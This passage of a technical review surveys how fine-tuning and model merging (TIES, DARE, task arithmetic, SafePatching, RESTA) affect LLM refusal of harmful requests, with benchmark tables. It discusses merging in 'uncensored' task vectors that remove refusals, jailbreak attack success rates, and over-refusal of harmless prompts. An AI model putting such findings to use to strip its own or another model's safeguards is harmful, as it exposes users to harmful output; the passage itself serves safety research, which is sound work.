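The mask has one trainable number for each entry of the task vector and is trained on new safety data. SOMF is therefore a form of safety training that can only adjust how much of each fine-tuning change to keep. This extra training may be why TinyLlama scored higher on CatQA after the repair than when it was first aligned.

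### Fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals

The papers introducing these three methods did not test whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents SafePatching, which starts from an aligned model that has not been fine-tuned further and tries to make it both safer and less prone to over-refusal.

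It uses two weight differences, or patches, which both come from the same harmful data. One pushes the model away from harmful answers, and the other makes it readier to answer in general. Since the patches pull in opposite directions, the method tries to apply them in different places. It scores each entry by multiplying the weight by the slope of the error at that weight and ignoring the sign. It then keeps entries that rank in the top a% for the safety patch but outside the top b% for the over-refusal patch. It fills up each patch with random entries until it holds a share p of them, and adds both:

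θ_new = θ_aligned + (αP_safety + βP_over-refusal) / p

Dividing by p makes up for the missing entries. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Attack success is the average over four jailbreak methods, on requests that were not in the training data. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a human annotator counted the refusals. General skill is the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

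| Model | Attack success | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.00% | 8.00% | 4.67% | 40.35 |
| RESTA with DARE | 35.50% | 66.33% | 41.60% | 39.39 |
| Safety patch alone | 7.00% | 10.67% | 12.80% | 39.27 |
| Both patches, random entries | 7.50% | 7.33% | 8.40% | 40.34 |
| SafePatching | 7.50% | 3.33% | 2.33% | 40.42 |

Selecting entries from the two patches worked no better or worse against attacks than picking them at random, but it reduced needless refusals by 4 points on XSTest and 6 on OKTest. The important entries for safety were mostly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers, while those for over-refusal were mostly in the attention parts of the lower layers.

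RESTA's 66% refusal rate on XSTest suggests that the correction can make a model refuse harmless requests, a side effect that Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure. But the model tested had lost no safety, so in their notation λ was zero and all of γv was overshoot. A model that had lost safety would probably refuse fewer harmless requests after the same correction, though nobody has shown how many fewer.

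### The case that safety is concentrated

The belief that safety takes up little of the network comes largely from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* inspired LSSF. They applied SVD to the outputs of each weight matrix to find the directions that matter for refusal. According to *LSSF*, they found that these directions are few and distinct from the ones that matter for general ability, and that the balance between the two varies by layer.

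Later work on individual neurons reached a similar view. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) argue in *Addition by Subtraction* that safety is fragile when it is concentrated in a few neurons, and that further training can spread it across more of the network. If they are right, concentration results from how a model was trained, and a selection rule that suits one model might not suit another.

### The case that safety has no subspace of its own

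In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has its own directions in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared two candidate subspaces with random directions. The first contained the strongest directions of the difference between the aligned and base models' weights. The second contained the strongest directions of the weight change from training the base models only on safe answers.

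In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples. Measured by squared size, the subspace contained the same share of both updates, and no more than random directions did. A safety subspace should contain a larger share of the harmful update. Updates inside the subspace had larger effects than equally large updates elsewhere, on both mathematical skill and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues concluded that any training has a strong effect in these directions.

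They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and deleted the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together, whereas harmfulness should have fallen faster if the harm were concentrated there. Deleting these directions also reduced mathematical skill more than deleting random ones did. They got the same result when they examined layers separately and when they used DPO alone for the safety training.

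One of their tables shows less one-sided results. They cite it for the deletion experiment, but its caption and numbers match keeping the chosen directions rather than deleting them. These are the results for the mixed data when half the directions remain. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, and harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model and measure | Aligned | Strongest half | Random half (same matrix) | Random half (random matrix) | Whole update |
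|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy | 47% | 55% | 53% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.68 | 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 61% | 65% | 64% | 64% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmfulness | 1.47 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy | 74% | 75% | 76% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.46 | 1.48 | 1.96 |

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the strongest directions gave no advantage in mathematics but raised harmfulness by 0.30, compared with 0.16 and 0.18 for random directions. The strongest directions may therefore matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, but this is weak evidence because the differences are small and the table has no error ranges.

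A third experiment measured how much the subspaces of different updates overlap, from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful updates should overlap most, since one builds safety and the other destroys it. Instead, the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most, and in the models trained only on safe answers, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. The experiment's design may partly explain the first result, because the harmful and mathematics updates both start from the same aligned model. The overlap measure also ignores sign, so it doesn't distinguish an update that reverses alignment from one that repeats it.

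These experiments weaken the case for projecting onto or away from the aligned-minus-base difference, as Safe LoRA does, but they don't rule out every kind of selection. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that there may be safety directions that these weight differences alone cannot reveal. They also did not test LSSF, which finds its directions from the model's outputs on harmful questions, or IRR, which picks individual weights using their signs.

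### What a successful repair says about storage

Changing a small part of the weights can restore safety even if safety depends on far more of them. Suppose a model refuses whenever two weights add up to at least 1, and alignment sets both to 0.6. Fine-tuning lowers the first to 0.2, so the sum falls to 0.8 and the model stops refusing. Raising the second to 1.0 restores refusal. This repair changes only the second weight, although refusal depends on both and fine-tuning damaged the first.

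The return of refusals is therefore weak evidence about where safety is. Wu and colleagues also restored safety by removing random changes, and Farn and colleagues did so by averaging with the aligned model. Better evidence is that changing a selected part reduces skill less than changing a random part of the same size, at equal safety. IRR passed this test. DARE was the only random comparison for LSSF and SOMF. It scales up the entries it keeps to preserve the overall effect, so it cannot show what a smaller random change would do. The LSSF experiment on general abilities also did not test the whole vector at lower strength, which might have kept much of the safety gain with less damage.

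A more demanding test is to freeze the selected weights and fine-tune the rest. If refusal were stored only in the frozen weights, it should survive. Yi and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical regions, and that further fine-tuning could still break the model's safety.

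## Does merging ordinary models damage their safety?

Most people who merge models want several skills in one model and do nothing to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The merged model's safety then depends mainly on the models they combine. If one of these parent models answers harmful requests, the merged model usually answers more of them. When every parent refuses, ordinary merges have mostly kept refusing, at least when the requests are plainly worded.

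### One unsafe parent

In 2024, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues published the first systematic study of the question, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They found that popular merging methods pass on a parent model's misalignment along with its skills, so one misaligned model can compromise a merge with aligned ones. To prevent this, they add synthetic safety data to the merging process. According to Ma and colleagues, Hammoud's team measured safety by having Llama Guard classify answers to a fixed set of prompts.

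Ma and colleagues later measured the effect in a more controlled way. They took three aligned models and two task vectors for each, one from harmless mathematics training and one from a public model altered to stop refusing. They merged each vector into its aligned model by four methods (linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES) at five coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, for a total of 120 merges. Each model then answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. They counted an answer as harmful only if both Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier labeled it unsafe. This rule agreed with the researchers' own labels on 84 of 100 sample answers.

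| Aligned model | Harmful response rate before merging | With the mathematics vector | With the uncensored vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | Below 20% throughout, 9% at lowest | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17% | Below 17% throughout, 7% at lowest | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48% | 51% to 65% | 51% to 65% |

On Qwen and Llama, the harmful response rate rose steadily with the uncensored vector's coefficient. The apparent safety gain from the mathematics vector came mostly from the judges mishandling requests to reproduce copyrighted text, so those results are better read as no change. Mistral answered almost half of the harmful requests before merging, and either vector made it somewhat less safe. Ma and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned model stays safe after a harmless merge, while a weakly aligned one loses safety in any merge. That is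 a general rule to draw from three models, only one of which was weakly aligned.

The four methods gave similar rates, within 3.5 percentage points of each other. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the damage comes from the task vector and not from the merging method. But each of their merges contained only one task vector. TIES resolves conflicts between vectors over whether to raise or lower a weight, and these can't occur with a single vector. At a coefficient of 1, plain task arithmetic reproduces the fine-tuned model. The experiment therefore shows how a fine-tuned model's damage carries over into an aligned one at different strengths, but not how several fine-tuned models interact.

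A base model is also an unsafe parent, even though nobody has tampered with it. In Hu and colleagues' mixtures, giving the base model a 10% share was enough to remove most or all of the gain on ToxiGen.

### Can safe parents make an unsafe merge?

Some later papers make a stronger claim. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), who introduce a merging method called AlignMerge in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, write that Hammoud and colleagues found highly misaligned merges "even when each component model is individually safe". They also say that Hammoud and colleagues tested Fisher-weighted averaging, in which a model's weights count for more in the average the more strongly its predictions depend on them.

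The original study supports neither statement, because its finding is about misaligned parents, as its subtitle indicates. Roy and colleagues contradict themselves in their next sentence by summarizing the study's central conclusion as one misaligned expert dominating the merged model. They also credit Hammoud and colleagues with MergeAlign, which is Thakkar and colleagues' method. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) and *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) correctly present the study as evidence about merging a misaligned model with others.

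Zhe and colleagues also tested merges in which no parent was deliberately unsafe. They fine-tuned aligned models separately on five harmless datasets: Alpaca, Dolly (another set of everyday instructions), GSM8K and two sets of programming tasks. They then merged the five models in all ten pairs and gave the merges plain harmful requests from AdvBench. For both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the harmful response rate averaged over the ten pairs was close to zero. One pair could still have been worse than the rest, but if the average were 1%, no pair could be above 10%.

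The mathematics merges on Qwen and Llama are consistent with this. Similarly, Yi and colleagues found that a plain average of four fine-tuned WizardLM models was about as safe on CatQA as the individual models, which had already lost much of their safety before merging.

In the measurements so far, ordinary merging passes on safety damage that the parent models already have, and there is little sign that it creates new damage when the parents are safe. Ten pairs of Llama-2 models and two mathematics vectors are a small sample of the merges people make, so this is not a guarantee. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) also shows that models can be built to be safe on their own but unsafe when merged.

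### Averaging damage and adding it up

The algebra from RESTA helps explain why safe parents usually give a safe merge. Suppose several models descend from the same aligned model, and fine-tuning moved model i by τ_ideal,i − λᵢv, where v is the safety vector and λᵢ is the amount of safety lost. An equal average of N such models is

θ_aligned + (1/N) × (sum of τ_ideal,i) − (average of λᵢ) × v

so the merged model loses only as much safety along v as its parents lost on average. Adding the full task vectors together gives a different result:

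θ_aligned + (sum of τ_ideal,i) − (sum of λᵢ) × v

Here the losses accumulate. Suppose a model keeps refusing as long as its loss stays below 0.5.

| Parents' losses | Each parent alone | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | Both refuse | 0.3, refuses | 0.6, stops refusing |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | The first has stopped refusing | 0.6, stops refusing | 1.2, stops refusing |
| 0.9, 0.0 and 0.0 | The first has stopped refusing | 0.3, refuses | 0.9, stops refusing |

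In the first row, two parents that pass a safety test unintentionally produce an unsafe merge. In the third, two safe parents outweigh an unsafe one. Whether one unsafe parent makes the merge unsafe therefore depends on how unsafe it is and how much weight it gets in the merge. The example ignores damage in other directions and assumes that refusal has a sharp threshold, which real models may not have. It still gives a reason to be careful with merges that add several task vectors at full strength.

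### When only one parent has the safety training

The calculation assumes that all the parents descend from a model that already refuses harmful requests. If refusal comes from only one parent, averaging dilutes it. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* tested this case with five LoRA experts for each of three small Qwen 3.5 models. One expert was trained on safety data from BeaverTails and the other four on mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual text. Averaging the five equally reduces the safety expert's weight change to a fifth of its original strength.

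The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that the merged model refused, so higher is safer. Each expert here was trained until its error on held-out examples was lowest.

| Model size | Simple average | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE + TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 7.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| 2 billion | 12.5% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 37.5% |
| 4 billion | 25.5% | 42.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

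The merging method matters a lot here, unlike in Ma and colleagues' merges with one task vector. Simple averaging did worst at every size, and the methods that trim or drop parts of each vector did best. The paper suggests that the safety expert's update is localized, so these methods preserve it while filtering out noise from the other updates.

Training the experts longer widened the gap. The largest TIES merge refused 68.5% of requests, the highest rate in the study, when its experts trained three times as long. The refusal rate of the simple average at that size fell to 6.0% when the experts trained five times as long. Even so, the largest model's TIES and DARE + TIES merges failed to refuse about a third to a half of the requests, so none of these recipes would be acceptable on its own for a public assistant.

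It's hard to tell from these rates how much safety the merged models lost, because the paper doesn't report how often the safety expert refused on its own. A refusal rate also counts every other reply as a failure, including nonsense. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the rates themselves.

The study also tried a greedy method, which adds experts one at a time and keeps each only if the merged model's held-out score improves. The resulting models refused about as rarely as those made by simple averaging, 12.5% of the time for the middle model and 23.0% for the largest. The paper suggests that the method may have discarded the safety expert for lowering the scores, which measured accuracy, and the same could happen whenever merges are selected by task score alone.

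### When refusal is the larger change

Refusal can also be the skill that a merged model keeps. Choudhary and colleagues fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, one to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests. They then merged the two copies in equal shares.

| Model | Refuses jailbreak prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Grades harm correctly |
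|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7% | 92.9% | 0.3% |
| Trained to grade harm | 0.8% | 100.0% | 77.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 88.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |
| Linear average | 81.1% | 81.0% | 12.7% |
| SLERP | 81.2% | 80.5% | 12.9% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 74.3% | 0.6% |
| DARE + TIES | 85.3% | 72.9% | 0.8% |

All four merges kept nearly all of the refusals and lost nearly all of the grading. One parent refused almost nothing, but it had learned to reply with a grade, which is neither a refusal nor help with the request. It was therefore not unsafe in the same sense as the unsafe models in Hammoud and colleagues' work, so the result is not a counterexample to their finding. The merges also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma.

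Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the weight changes. In every layer, refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as grading training had, probably in part because it used about 262,000 examples, compared with 9,000 for grading. The two task vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011. One skill still collapsed, although Ilharco and colleagues had guessed that perpendicular vectors interfere little with each other.

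To check the explanation, the researchers retrained the refusal model on a smaller dataset of 9,000 examples, which produced a smaller update. The retrained model refused 77.0% of the jailbreak prompts by itself. After merging, the rate was 58.8% with linear averaging and 29.2% with DARE and TIES, the latter about the same as the original Gemma. The smaller update did lose more refusals in merging, but grading still didn't recover, reaching 20.0% at best, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller dataset also produced a model that was worse at refusing before merging. Choudhary and colleagues note that merging the original two models after scaling their updates to the same length would separate these two causes, but they left that experiment for later.

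This suggests comparing the length of a safety expert's task vector with the others' before choosing each model's share of the merge. A safety vector much shorter than the rest may have almost no effect, and a much longer one may make the merged model over-refuse.

### How hard the test questions are

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. AdvBench requests are blunt, so an aligned model can lose some of its safety and still refuse nearly all of them. HarmBench is harder. Ma and colleagues' Llama-3.1 answered 17% of its requests before any merging. The two figures come from different models, so the gap between them doesn't reflect test difficulty alone. Still, a near-zero rate of harmful answers on AdvBench doesn't show how the same merge would do on HarmBench.

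Bhardwaj and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B answered a third of CatQA's harmful questions after fine-tuning on English Alpaca, but Zhe and colleagues' merges, which included a Llama-2 model trained on Alpaca, answered almost nothing harmful on AdvBench. Zhe and colleagues' fine-tuning may have been gentler, or merging may have weakened the Alpaca model's changes. The judge probably also contributed to the difference, because it was told to ignore vague or very short harmful answers. Testing the parents and the merges on the same harder questions would show how much of the difference each factor explains.

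## Do TIES and DARE discard the small weight changes that safety depends on?

TIES and DARE both discard part of each task vector before combining it with the others. TIES keeps only the largest weight changes, so if refusal depends on many small ones, it could remove refusals while leaving task scores intact. DARE chooses which changes to discard at random.

### How TIES works

TIES (short for "trim, elect sign and merge") comes from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*. They found that most of a task vector seems to be redundant. Across eleven tasks, models that kept only the largest 20% of their weight changes scored about as well as the full models. They also found that two task vectors often push the same weight in opposite directions, so averaging them shrinks changes that both models need. TIES tackles both problems in three steps:

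1. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
2. At each weight, add up the surviving entries and take the sign of the total as the elected sign.
3. At each weight, average the surviving entries that have the elected sign, and ignore all the others.

The merged model is θ₀ + λτ_merged, where θ₀ is the shared ancestor. The defaults are k = 20 and λ = 1. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, with two task vectors, TIES averages two surviving entries if they agree in sign and keeps the larger one if they conflict.

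The example below merges a mathematics vector with large changes and a safety vector with small ones. Each vector has five entries, given in thousandths, of which the merge keeps three.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics vector | 2.0 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Safety vector | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Mathematics, trimmed | 2.0 | −1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
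| Safety, trimmed | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + | + | none |
| TIES result | 2.0 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 1.7 | −1.8 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At weight 1 the safety vector's sign loses the vote, so TIES discards its change. At weight 2 the two vectors have the same sign, so TIES averages their changes. At weight 4 TIES trimmed the mathematics entry because it was too small, so the safety change enters the merge at full strength.

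TIES trims each vector by comparing its entries only with each other, so the safety vector keeps three entries here however small it is overall. If all its entries were ten times larger, TIES would keep the same three, but the safety vector would now win the vote at weight 1, and the result would be −3.0, −1.8, 1.2, 4.0 and 0. The overall size of a vector therefore affects the vote and the averaging but not the trimming.

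Safety changes could therefore be small in two ways. The whole safety vector could be short compared with the others, so it would lose votes on the signs of merged changes. Or refusal could depend on the smaller entries within the safety vector, which trimming removes even if the vector is long.

Raising k protects more of the safety vector's small entries from the trim but exposes more of them to the vote, because the two vectors' surviving entries overlap more often. Suppose that large entries fall in random positions and that signs agree half the time. With k = 20, about 80% of the safety vector's surviving entries are at positions where the other vector's entry was trimmed, and about 10% are at positions where the other vector's surviving entry has the opposite sign. With k = 90, the share facing an opposite sign rises to about 45%.

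### How DARE works

DARE ("drop and rescale") comes from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*. It sets each entry δ of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p:

δ̂ = 0 with probability p

δ̂ = δ / (1 − p) with probability 1 − p

The average of δ̂ over many random draws is (1 − p) × δ / (1 − p) = δ. Each output of a layer is a sum of weights times inputs, so the expected output is also unchanged. DARE drops changes at random, regardless of their size. With p = 0.5, one draw might turn the safety vector in the example into −0.6, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0, losing its largest entry and keeping its smallest.

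DARE's random dropping adds noise. If n entries contribute equally to an output and the drop rate is p, the random error is typically about √(p / ((1 − p)n)) of their total. For 4,096 entries, that is about 1% at p = 0.3 and 5% at p = 0.9. Real contributions differ in size and partly cancel, so the error is usually larger. Wider layers sum more entries, which may be why Yu and colleagues found that larger models tolerate higher drop rates.

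Yu and colleagues used DARE to remove 90% of the changes from fine-tuned models with little loss of skill, and up to 99% in a 70-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the remaining changes is essential, since dropping 30% or 40% without it made the models noticeably worse. DARE also needs the changes to be small. Ordinary fine-tuning usually moves each weight by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining can quickly produce changes of about 0.03, and DARE then stops working. In large language models, Yu and colleagues tested only mathematics, code and instruction following, so their results don't show how much of a safety vector DARE can drop.

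DARE prepares task vectors for merging, and another method has to combine them. In DARE + TIES, DARE first randomly drops entries from each vector and rescales the rest, and TIES then chooses a sign for each parameter based on the remaining entries. A task vector with a small norm can still be outweighed in that choice, in which case TIES discards its entries with the opposite sign.

### The case that choosing by size harms safety

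The main proponents of this view are Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025). In *LED-Merging*, they argue that merging methods that select weights by the size of their changes fail to identify the weights that matter for safety. They also blame interference, because the weights most important for safety overlap with those most important for mathematics and code, especially in the attention layers. Their method selects weights by how strongly the model's predictions depend on them.

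As evidence, they merged an instruction-tuned model with mathematics and code models that share its base. The table compares TIES with task arithmetic, which adds scaled task vectors without trimming or voting. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench figures are harmful response rates. Skill is measured by accuracy on GSM8K or, for the two merges with only a code model, by pass rate on MBPP, a set of short programming problems.

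| Merge | HarmBench, arithmetic | HarmBench, TIES | SORRY-Bench, arithmetic | SORRY-Bench, TIES | Skill, arithmetic | Skill, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 26.50% | 35.75% | 28.89% | 37.11% | 54.59 | 55.37 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 38.00% | 45.00% | 31.11% | 46.44% | 37.8 | 41.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 32.00% | 41.25% | 38.44% | 46.44% | 13.12 | 53.01 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 55.75% | 62.00% | 69.55% | 79.78% | 60.88 | 59.21 |
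| WizardLM-13B, mathematics | 31.75% | 39.50% | 34.67% | 40.00% | 61.94 | 65.58 |
| WizardLM-13B, code | 37.00% | 37.00% | 35.56% | 43.56% | 33.20 | 33.00 |
| WizardLM-13B, both | 35.00% | 38.25% | 37.78% | 40.22% | 61.56 | 62.92 |

TIES was less safe in six of the seven merges on HarmBench and in all seven on SORRY-Bench. The pattern is consistent, but it doesn't show that trimming caused the lower safety. Ma, Liu and colleagues didn't measure the size of the safety changes. Their safety vector for Llama-3 is the difference between the Instruct model and its base, so it includes all of Meta's chat training. Their results don't show whether that vector is shorter or longer than the mathematics and code vectors.

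Trimming was also mild in their experiments. They searched over versions of TIES that kept 50%, 70% or 90% of each vector's entries, far more than the default 20%. If a vector's entries follow a bell curve, the smallest half accounts for only about 7% of its squared length, and the smallest tenth for almost none. Trimming could explain a rise of nine points only if refusal depended heavily on those tiny changes.

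*When Skills Meet Safety* partly tests this, because its TIES merges contained only one task vector, so TIES still trimmed small changes but had no conflicts between vectors to resolve. The uncensored vector did about as much damage in these merges as under plain averaging or task arithmetic. Changes that remove refusal evidently survive trimming, and perhaps changes that build refusal do too.

A simpler explanation is that TIES may pass on more of what the partner models learned, including their tendency to answer harmful requests, because it keeps unopposed changes at full strength. This would make the merged models less safe even if trimming removed nothing from the safety vector. Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone answered 21.50% of the HarmBench requests, while the mathematics model answered 42.00% and the code model 61.25%. TIES also had the higher skill score in five of the seven merges, which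 is consistent with this explanation.

Task arithmetic may also look safer than it is. Its three-way Llama merge solved only 13.12% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 81.05% for the Instruct model, and a model this damaged may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer coherent ones. Ma, Liu and colleagues warn about this. Another of their merged models replied to harmful requests by repeating its instructions, which lowered its harmful response rate without making it safer.

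In ordinary merges, safety mostly tracked the parents, but two pairs produced merges that were less safe than either parent. WizardLM answered 28.25% of the HarmBench requests and its code partner answered 15.50%, but both merging methods produced a model that answered 37.00%. The TIES merge of Mistral answered 62.00%, while its parents answered 54.75% and 46.00%. None of these parents was well aligned, so the results don't show that safe parents make an unsafe merge.

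### When TIES keeps more refusal

TIES did better than task arithmetic in the merges of five small Qwen experts, where only one expert had safety training. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* repeated those merges with experts trained for between a quarter and five times the length that gave the lowest held-out error. At 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, TIES refused more HarmBench requests than task arithmetic at all eight training lengths. The 2-billion-parameter model was different:

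| Training length (2-billion model) | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE + TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 9.5% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| 1× | 30.0% | 36.0% | 37.5% |
| 2× | 29.5% | 20.5% | 36.0% |
| 3× | 30.5% | 16.5% | 40.5% |
| 5× | 30.0% | 23.5% | 45.5% |

If TIES generally discarded safety, refusal would be low throughout. Its early advantage may come from how it averages. With k at 50, about two of the other four experts would have a surviving entry at any given weight, and if signs were random, about one of those would agree with the safety expert. TIES would then divide the safety change by about two where the safety expert's sign wins the vote, whereas a plain average always divides it by five.

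The drop for longer-trained experts could mean that the other vectors grew faster than the safety vector and began to outweigh it. The study does not report vector lengths, so this is only a guess. All five experts were trained on 10,000 examples with the same recipe, which makes large differences in length less likely than in merges of models from different developers.

### Refusal as the larger change

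The most direct evidence on size comes from Choudhary and colleagues, who merged a Gemma-3-1B model trained to refuse jailbreaks with another trained to grade harm. The refusal vector was longer, and refusal survived all four merges while grading collapsed. Merging therefore does not always erase safety.

In their measurements, the refusal update had a length of 0.84 to 1.41 in each transformer block, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading update. Where the two pushed a weight in opposite directions, the refusal change was larger, and so won, 73.5% of the time. If the entries of both vectors followed bell curves, a vector four to five times as long would win 84% to 87% of conflicts. A small number of very large changes therefore probably accounts for much of the refusal vector's length.

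SLERP matched the plain average almost exactly because the merging software switches to straight-line averaging when the cosine similarity is above 0.9995. In every layer, both models' weights had a cosine similarity above 0.9998 with the original model's weights.

Retraining the refusal model on matched data, with only as many examples as the grading model had, reduced the share of its weight changes larger than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%.

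| Model | Refuses jailbreaks, full data | Refuses jailbreaks, matched data | Grades harm, full data | Grades harm, matched data | Answers harmless prompts, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to refuse | 88.0% | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 69.1% |
| Linear average | 81.1% | 58.8% | 12.7% | 10.5% | 81.9% |
| SLERP | 81.2% | 58.8% | 12.9% | 10.5% | 81.9% |
| TIES | 82.2% | 69.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 79.1% |
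| DARE + TIES | 85.3% | 29.2% | 0.8% | 20.0% | 92.4% |

All four merges refused less when the refusal update was smaller, as an account based on relative size predicts. DARE + TIES changed the most, refusing barely more often than the original Gemma (28.7%) and recovering some grading ability. TIES, which trims by size, kept 69.2% refusal out of a possible 77.0%. We would expect it to lose more if refusal depended on the small changes that trimming removes. DARE's random drop did far more damage than the trim, and its noise may matter more in a model with only a billion parameters.

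Relative size doesn't explain everything, since grading accuracy stayed near zero under TIES even with matched data. Grading may also be fragile because it requires a specific output format. A small disturbance could make a model fail at it almost completely, while refusal could survive in a weaker form. A model that picked one of the four grades at random would be right about 25% of the time, and every merged model scored below that, so many of their replies probably weren't grades.

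The number of parts that survive a merge is also a poor guide to what the merged model can do. Attention heads are the parallel units that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Choudhary and colleagues searched for the heads each model needs by replacing each candidate head's output with its average and keeping the smallest set that preserved performance to within 3%. Of Gemma's 104 heads, the grading model needed 76 and the refusal model 63, with 46 in common. The merged models still needed 49% to 65% of the grading model's heads, yet none could grade. The DARE + TIES merge with the full data needed only 5 of the 17 heads specific to refusal, yet still refused 85.3% of jailbreaks. The search finds one workable set of heads for each model, so a different search might have found others.

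### DARE before a safety vector

RESTA uses DARE differently, to weaken the damage from fine-tuning before adding the safety vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning changes with p = 0.3 and left the safety vector whole. They reasoned that dropping changes would remove some that oppose safety and give the safety vector more room to work. But the rescaling restores the expected size of the harmful part along with everything else:

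average of DARE(τ_ideal − λv) = τ_ideal − λv

Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the rescaling might cancel the benefit. On CatQA, DARE alone did very little:

| Fine-tuned model (LoRA) | Without DARE | With DARE |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.03% | 37.70% |
| Hindi | 21.16% | 8.97% |
| English | 33.21% | 31.98% |
| Code | 46.39% | 48.39% |
| Mathematics | 31.07% | 30.47% |
| Average | 33.57% | 31.50% |

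The whole net improvement came from the Hindi model, while the average of the other four rose by about half a point. With full fine-tuning, the average fell only from 22.16% to 22.02%. DARE's effect on any one model depends on which entries it randomly drops, so repeating the Hindi experiment with other random draws would show whether the gain was due to chance. The Hindi LoRA model also improved on the three other English test sets, but by much less.

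After LoRA fine-tuning, combining DARE with RESTA's safety vector lowered the average harmful response rate slightly, from 13.22% with RESTA alone to 12.17% on CatQA and by 0.4 to 1.7 points on the other sets. After full fine-tuning, averages calculated from the figures for each domain show that the rate fell from 4.68% to 4.34% on CatQA but rose slightly on the other three sets. Average task performance changed by less than 0.3 points in both cases.

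Djuhera and colleagues found a larger trade-off between safety and skill when they used DARE to combine the fine-tuned and safety updates in their own version of RESTA. For Qwen-2-7B, the repaired models were safer but less skilled with DARE than with plain addition, and keeping fewer entries made the trade-off worse.

### TIES inside SafeMERGE

Djuhera and colleagues also tried TIES and DARE in SafeMERGE, as replacements for the weighted average of the fine-tuned adapter and the refusal adapter in the selected layers. DARE followed the plain average closely, with harmful response rates on DirectHarm within 0.7 points and task skill within 0.4. TIES did not:

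| Model and task | Skill, original | Skill, average | Skill, TIES | Harmful, original | Harmful, average | Harmful, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 22.67 | 26.96 | 26.46 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 55.20 | 72.20 | 55.20 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.80 | 78.50 | 74.20 | 11.3% | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 74.40 | 79.00 | 74.60 | 11.3% | 9.1% | 13.8% |
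| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 58.38 | 72.90 | 60.73 | 18.2% | 8.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B, medical | 73.60 | 80.30 | 75.40 | 18.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.60 | 78.40 | 56.70 | 14.2% | 10.1% | 15.5% |
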